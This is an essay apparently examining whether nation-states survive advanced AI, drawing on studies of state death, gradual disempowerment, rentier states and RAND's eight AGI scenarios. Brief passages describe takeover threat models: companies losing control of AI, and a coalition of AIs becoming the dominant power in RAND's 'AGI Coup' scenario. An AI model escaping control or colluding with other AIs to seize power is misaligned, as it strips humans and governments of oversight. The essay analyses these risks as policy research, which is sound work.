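About half the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist, according to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal in *State Death*. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, have been the most likely to die, because each rival fears that the other will take the territory first. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, divided Poland in 1939.

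Few states have died violently since 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Most of the other states that disappeared broke up from inside, like the Soviet Union, or merged by agreement, like East Germany. Fazal attributes the change largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld.

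This record is reassuring only if the norm holds. Fazal warns that violent state deaths could become common again if American power or preferences shifted, and a singularity could change both within a few years. The nineteenth century, when the number of sovereign states fell sharply, may be a closer parallel than the period since 1945, because some countries industrialised long before the rest.

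The norm has also protected whole states better than their borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, but Ukraine is still a state. Fazal's definition concerns formal control of foreign policy, so a government could pass the test while a company or a machine made most of its decisions.

### What governments control now

Governments have considerable power over the hardware that advanced AI needs. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten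 Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

In October, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or an app, or technology that developers have already made public. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). The exemptions follow the limits of what a government can enforce, since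 it can stop chips at customs but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The American government has less control over its companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with them on 29 September 2026, consists of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. A company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law, and each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

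A few of these companies also have the strongest models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both laboratories have internal systems far more powerful than their public ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, about ten minds would decide almost everything, and whoever controlled those minds would not need other people.

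A government could respond by taking over. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, argues that existing laws are adequate for this if officials take the security risk seriously. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. American history suggests some caution about relying on existing laws. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. But Congress could have granted that authority, and no steel company could have resisted the army.

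An AI company's ability to resist a government depends on how much it can do for itself. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine robotics companies whose machines mine, manufacture and fight. Their employees gradually become more loyal to the company than to the country, and a clash over an unauthorised counterattack turns into several civil wars. The story is one of several written to show how AI could lead to human extinction, not to forecast events. Companies like these would be state-like entities. Today's AI companies still buy their chips and electricity from others and rely on the police for protection, so a government that acted soon could impose its will on them. This would be harder once the government's own ministries and weapons ran on the companies' models.

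### When a state no longer needs its people

A government could win that contest and still stop serving its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how this could happen without a coup, a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in ability. The argument also covers economies and cultures, but applied to states it has six steps.

1. States broadly give people what they want, but nothing about a state guarantees this.
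2. People keep states in line deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply because states need their work.
3. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a state already gains from harming its people, AI would help it to do so more effectively.
5. States, economies and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one spreads to the others.
6. Together, these failures could leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even unable to feed themselves.

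The argument rests mostly on the claim that states behave well because they need their people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive to their subjects. Governments built schools to get skilled workers and extended political rights to get willing soldiers. Even dictators have needed people to guard them, and guards can refuse orders. In August 1991, a KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

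Governments' need for their people has never been enough by itself to restrain them. The Soviet Union depended on tens of millions of workers and soldiers during the Second World War but gave them few rights. The argument requires only that this need has been one of the main restraints on governments, and that the others would be too weak without it.

This restraint could weaken quickly if machines came to produce most income. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose a government taxes all income at 30%. Out of every 100 units of income, workers earn 60 and pay 18 of the 30 units of tax. If machines then raise total income to 1,000 units while wages stay at 60, the government collects 300 units and workers still pay 18, so their share of tax revenue falls from 60% to 6%.

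$$\frac{18}{30} = 60\% \qquad\text{falls to}\qquad \frac{18}{300} = 6\%.$$

The workers are no poorer, but a general strike that once threatened most of the government's income would now cost it very little.

Automating the army and police would remove a more basic restraint, the chance that the people with the weapons will change sides. People could also lose control of the legal system, though less noticeably. If machines drafted and interpreted statutes, the law could become too complicated for people to follow without a machine's help. Governments would have strong reasons to accept these changes, because a country that kept people in slow or costly roles might fall behind rivals that automated them. Officials might also welcome assistants that took no bribes and built no power bases.

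An obvious remedy is to tax the profits from machines and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who used to support the government would now depend on it for their living, so the balance of power would shift from citizens to the state.

### Oil states and pensioners

States funded by oil or minerals, known as rentier states, offer a partial test of whether a state can last without much of its citizens' labour or money. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence, and these states have shown that it can, since they can fund themselves without taxing many people. Kuwait has no personal income tax, and its emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and cannot vote.

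The Gulf states give their citizens little say but look after them fairly well, with free schools, free health care and comfortable public jobs. This may be partly because a rich ruler finds generosity cheaper than repression. It is also because the ruler still needs loyal people in the army and the palace guard. Oil money removes the need for taxes but not for soldiers, so the Gulf states are not evidence of how a government would behave if it needed neither.

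The examples of Norway and Botswana suggest that the institutions a country has when it becomes rich affect how it is governed afterward. Norway was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Botswana became rich from diamonds soon after independence in 1966 and kept holding elections, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. On this evidence, today's democracies would have better prospects than today's dictatorships. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs them to run the country.

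Pensioners are perhaps the best evidence that law and elections can protect people even when the state does not need their work. They do little paid work and no military service, but rich democracies spend about 8% of national income on public pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and governments that try to cut their payments often suffer politically. But pensioners are protected partly because workers expect to grow old themselves and the officials who send out the payments have parents. If machines did all the work, the state would no longer depend on people who share its citizens' position.

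Elections also need somebody to carry out the result. A defeated president leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers stop obeying him or her. Machines could do this too if their makers designed them to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that two countries could sign a treaty that verifiably restricted what their automated armies would do. A country might use the same method to bind its own army to its constitution, so that no drone would fire on a crowd of voters or obey a president whose term had ended. Such an army could be more dependable than the KGB unit of 1991, since nobody could have counted on that unit to refuse.

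Much would depend on the order of events. A legislature can insist on such a design while soldiers are still human and expect the army to accept it, but it would have no way to enforce that demand once a president has a machine army that obeys only the president. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that regimes could entrench themselves with the same surveillance and lie detection that might make a singleton permanent. These tools could expose a planned coup, so they would tend to preserve whatever kind of government first controlled them.

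### States that grow too strong or too weak

Kulveit and colleagues mostly fear that states will no longer have to listen to their citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, think that states could also become too weak to govern. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the power of the state and the power of society balance. A state outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan", which dominates its society, or an "absent Leviathan", which is too weak to keep order or protect rights.

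*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI to trace countries' paths through this scheme. Britain stays inside the corridor, with state and society growing strong together, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of the Congo scores only about 3.2 for both state and society, compared with 5.7 and 6.4 for Colombia. These scores are best treated as illustrations, because the paper places a peak of state power under the dictator Mobutu before the collapse around independence in 1960, but he did not take full power until 1965.

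AGI could push a country in either direction, because it would change how much a government can measure. A state can regulate only what it can measure, which is why governments keep registers of births, land and companies. AI could watch every camera and read every account, so a government could enforce every rule against everyone. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to recall its self-driving software in 2022 because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers do this all the time and police usually ignore it, and many laws are tolerable only because they are enforced this loosely.

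Citizens and companies would have the same technology as governments. They could use it to invent false identities, build financial structures too complex for inspectors to untangle, or generate more activity than officials could review. If billions of software agents were trading and negotiating for their owners, a tax office with the staff and methods of 2026 could not keep up. New organisations made up of thousands of agents might also provide better services than the government, which would give people less reason to accept its authority.

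The two dangers can occur together. A government might know every citizen's movements but be unable to understand the accounts of the company that supplies its surveillance. It would be despotic towards ordinary people and nearly absent towards its most powerful residents. The corridor does not describe this case well because it treats society as one side of a balance, whereas here power would have moved to one small part of society.

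Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping people in charge of official decisions while giving governments capable AI of their own. They also favour tools that let an inspector check one fact without seeing everything else. This advice is sensible while officials can still understand what their systems are doing. It is less useful after that, because an official who approves a thousand decisions a minute is not really making them.

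### Old claims to property and territory

Whether a country survives also depends on whether anyone would still honour its claim to its land. Writers on AI have discussed the similar question of private wealth in more detail. Rudolf Laine argued in an essay on capital and human ambition that a singularity would freeze the distribution of wealth. Machines would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could rise by talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good investment advice and earn the same return. If all fortunes grew a thousandfold, a person with $10,000 would have $10 million and a person with $1 billion would have $1 trillion, still 100,000 times as much. Laine thought the world would at best resemble a much richer and more static Norway.

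Scott Alexander replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Among many possible escapes, he found it fairly likely that governments would intervene. If several companies or many smaller institutions had powerful AI, none could gather enough allies to overthrow the government, and the usual democratic rules would still apply. Voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them might be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who do nothing. A tax that kept the return on wealth below the economy's growth rate would slowly shrink every fortune's share of total wealth. If the economy grew by 20% a year and fortunes by 10% after tax, a family that began with 1% of all wealth would have about 0.013% after fifty years.

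Laine assumes that somebody would keep enforcing old property rights, while Alexander's tax assumes a state strong enough to override them. Either way, a deed has value only if someone is willing to enforce it. Countries are in a weaker position than landowners, because no higher court has an army to enforce their borders. They rely on other countries to respect those borders or on their own ability to defend them.

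Powerful newcomers might respect old borders out of self-interest. If they held titles of their own, ignoring Belgium's claim to its territory could make their own claims less secure. But they could respect one another's claims without respecting everyone's. Colonial powers usually recognised each other's possessions while taking land from the people who already lived there. Carvalho (2025) describes a small risk that AGI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, and considers the colonial devastation of Indigenous societies the closest precedent. Advanced minds that could verify one another's promises might treat human governments as those empires treated their subjects.

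If people settled space, today's borders could come to matter much less, even if everyone respected them. France could keep all its current territory and still become as minor a power as Andorra. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body, so today's states have no territory beyond the Earth to carry over. Alexander points out that the galaxy has 400 billion stars, more than 130 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. He imagines some billionaires ruling colony worlds as immortal god-kings and competing for settlers by offering good living conditions. These colonies would be states, but hardly nation-states.

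### RAND's eight scenarios

The fullest attempt to describe what AGI might do to particular countries comes from RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether one actor or many develop AGI, and in whether the result strengthens the United States, its adversaries or neither, or development stops.

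| Scenario | Who develops AGI | What happens to states |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Laboratories in several countries | The United States and its allies pull ahead of China and Russia |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, about equally | Each tries to tie other countries to its own AI |
| The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | Companies, criminals and radicals overstretch governments |
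| The Corked Bottle | Nobody openly, after an accident and a treaty | The United States and China evade the treaty and suspect each other |
| The New '90s | American companies, closely tied to their government | The United States dominates |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in putting it to use | China gains influence abroad while the United States struggles at home |
| The AGI Coup | A few hasty companies, which lose control of it | A coalition of AIs becomes the dominant power |
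| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States, until China reacts | China risks war, perhaps over Taiwan, to avoid falling behind for good |

Neither the United States nor China disappears in any of the eight scenarios, although governments in general lose control in the coup scenario and much of their authority in the frontier scenario. This is weaker evidence for survival than it looks, because Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers and sorted the outcomes by their effect on American power, so they largely took the existence of the United States for granted. They also chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and most of the people they interviewed were experts on AI. Small countries appear mainly as allies, customers or places to fight over.

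The scenarios are useful mainly for the assumptions behind them. The Wild Frontier assumes that AGI is cheap and easy to copy, while Cold War 2 assumes that it stays so expensive that only large firms and states can afford it. If the cost of training fell sharply after the first systems appeared, the world could move from Cold War 2 to the Wild Frontier within a few years. A country that had survived by controlling chips would then need another source of power.

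Authoritarian Advantage depends on AI giving dictators honest advice, which they lack because their subordinates tell them what they want to hear. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives two reasons to expect AI to weaken authoritarian governments instead. These governments rule by threatening people, and they cannot frighten software into confessing or complying. Many of them also justify themselves by economic growth, so they would be in danger if AI left large numbers of citizens without work. The second reason is weaker because, although unemployed citizens have overthrown governments in the past, a government with machine police might not have to fear them.

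*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, observes that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received comparatively little rigorous attention. Researchers have given even less attention to what would happen to the other 190 or so countries.

### Why governments change slowly

RAND's scenarios mostly describe sudden shifts in power between countries. Sandberg expects government institutions to change slowly, even if superintelligence arrives as early as 2030. In a July 2025 interview, Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, he blamed this partly on people protecting their jobs. Hospitals around the world adopted the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, within about ten years because it changed nobody's work, while keyhole surgery took a generation because surgeons had to learn a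 new way to operate.

Companies face the same resistance, but new companies can replace them. An engineer whose employer won't change can leave and start a rival firm with a million software employees, whereas hardly anyone can found a rival country. Sandberg could offer only partial examples, such as Estonia, which built much of its administration from scratch after regaining independence in 1991. Governments also take in very little information from their citizens. He estimated that American voters together send their government about half a bit per second by choosing a president every four years.

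Sandberg expected leaders to face growing pressure to listen to superintelligent advisers. A president who ignored one would do worse than a foreign rival who listened, just as a manager would do worse than a competitor. Governments would probably begin by automating routine approvals and emergency responses, where waiting for a person does the most harm. He thought that by 2040 the world might look much as it does now but work very differently.

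Inertia could help an existing state or harm it. It preserves courts, elections and the habit of obeying them for a few more years, which matters if the rules for machine armies must be in place before the armies are. But a government that takes ten years to understand a technology cannot regulate one that changes every month. If its companies and rivals adapt faster, it could keep its offices and procedures while others made the important decisions.

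Sandberg said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he didn't know whether superintelligence would preserve today's institutions or replace them. He said existing institutions would use AI to defend themselves, and that armies especially have the resources to do so. But he also recalled that the industrial revolution began in a Europe ruled by kings and queens and ended with parliaments in charge, though no one had intended it to weaken the monarchs. Many of those monarchies still exist. The British crown is legally continuous with the one that governed before the steam engine, but the monarch now signs laws that others write. A nation-state could survive a singularity in the same way, keeping its name and ceremonies but little power to make decisions.

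### Great powers and small states

Great powers and small states would face different risks. A great power with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer, and its rivals have good reason to keep treating it as the same legal person. It is therefore likely to survive as a legal entity unless it breaks up from inside, as the Soviet Union did, or a singleton abolishes it.

Small states depend on other countries' restraint. Those that lie between rivals or hold something scarce would be in the most danger. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is exposed in both ways, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. A remote country with few resources would be safer, because a conqueror would gain little. A great power would lose almost nothing by leaving it formally independent, and might even want its vote at the United Nations. Most small countries could plausibly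 continue to exist in law for as long as other governments find recognised borders useful.

The United States and China are not certain to keep control, but they have the best chance because the data centres, chips and leading companies are mostly within their reach. Each government would have to assert its authority over those companies before it came to depend on them completely, and the United States has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. If either country outgrew the rest of the world, the other might keep only formal independence.

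Most small states could not build frontier AI systems and would have to buy them. A country that ran its tax office, courts and border posts on a foreign model would give the supplier, and the supplier's government, the power to read its files or switch the model off. It could instead run an open model on its own computers, if the transition were slow enough that being some months behind the frontier didn't matter. Small countries could also share the cost of their own systems, as NATO members share the cost of defence. Many small countries already rely on others for their security, so they have never fully had the kind of control they would be losing.

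Great powers may be more dangerous to their own citizens than small states are. A government that owns the data centres, the robot factories and an automated army has the least need for its people's work, taxes or loyalty. It might keep serving them out of habit or conviction, or because its machines followed the constitution, but nothing would force it to. A small state that could not automate everything would need its people for longer, which would protect them unless a foreign patron supplied the ruler with money and machine police. RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario includes a version of this, in which China wins influence in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East partly by offering surveillance systems.

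A country's size may therefore matter less to its citizens than what it settles beforehand. Norway had working elections before it had oil, as Botswana did before it had diamonds, and both countries kept their elections afterwards. A country has a fair chance of continuing to serve its people if its courts can already overrule its government and its legislature decides whom the machines obey while most of its soldiers are still human. If it automates its army first, its people would depend on the goodwill of whoever commands that army.
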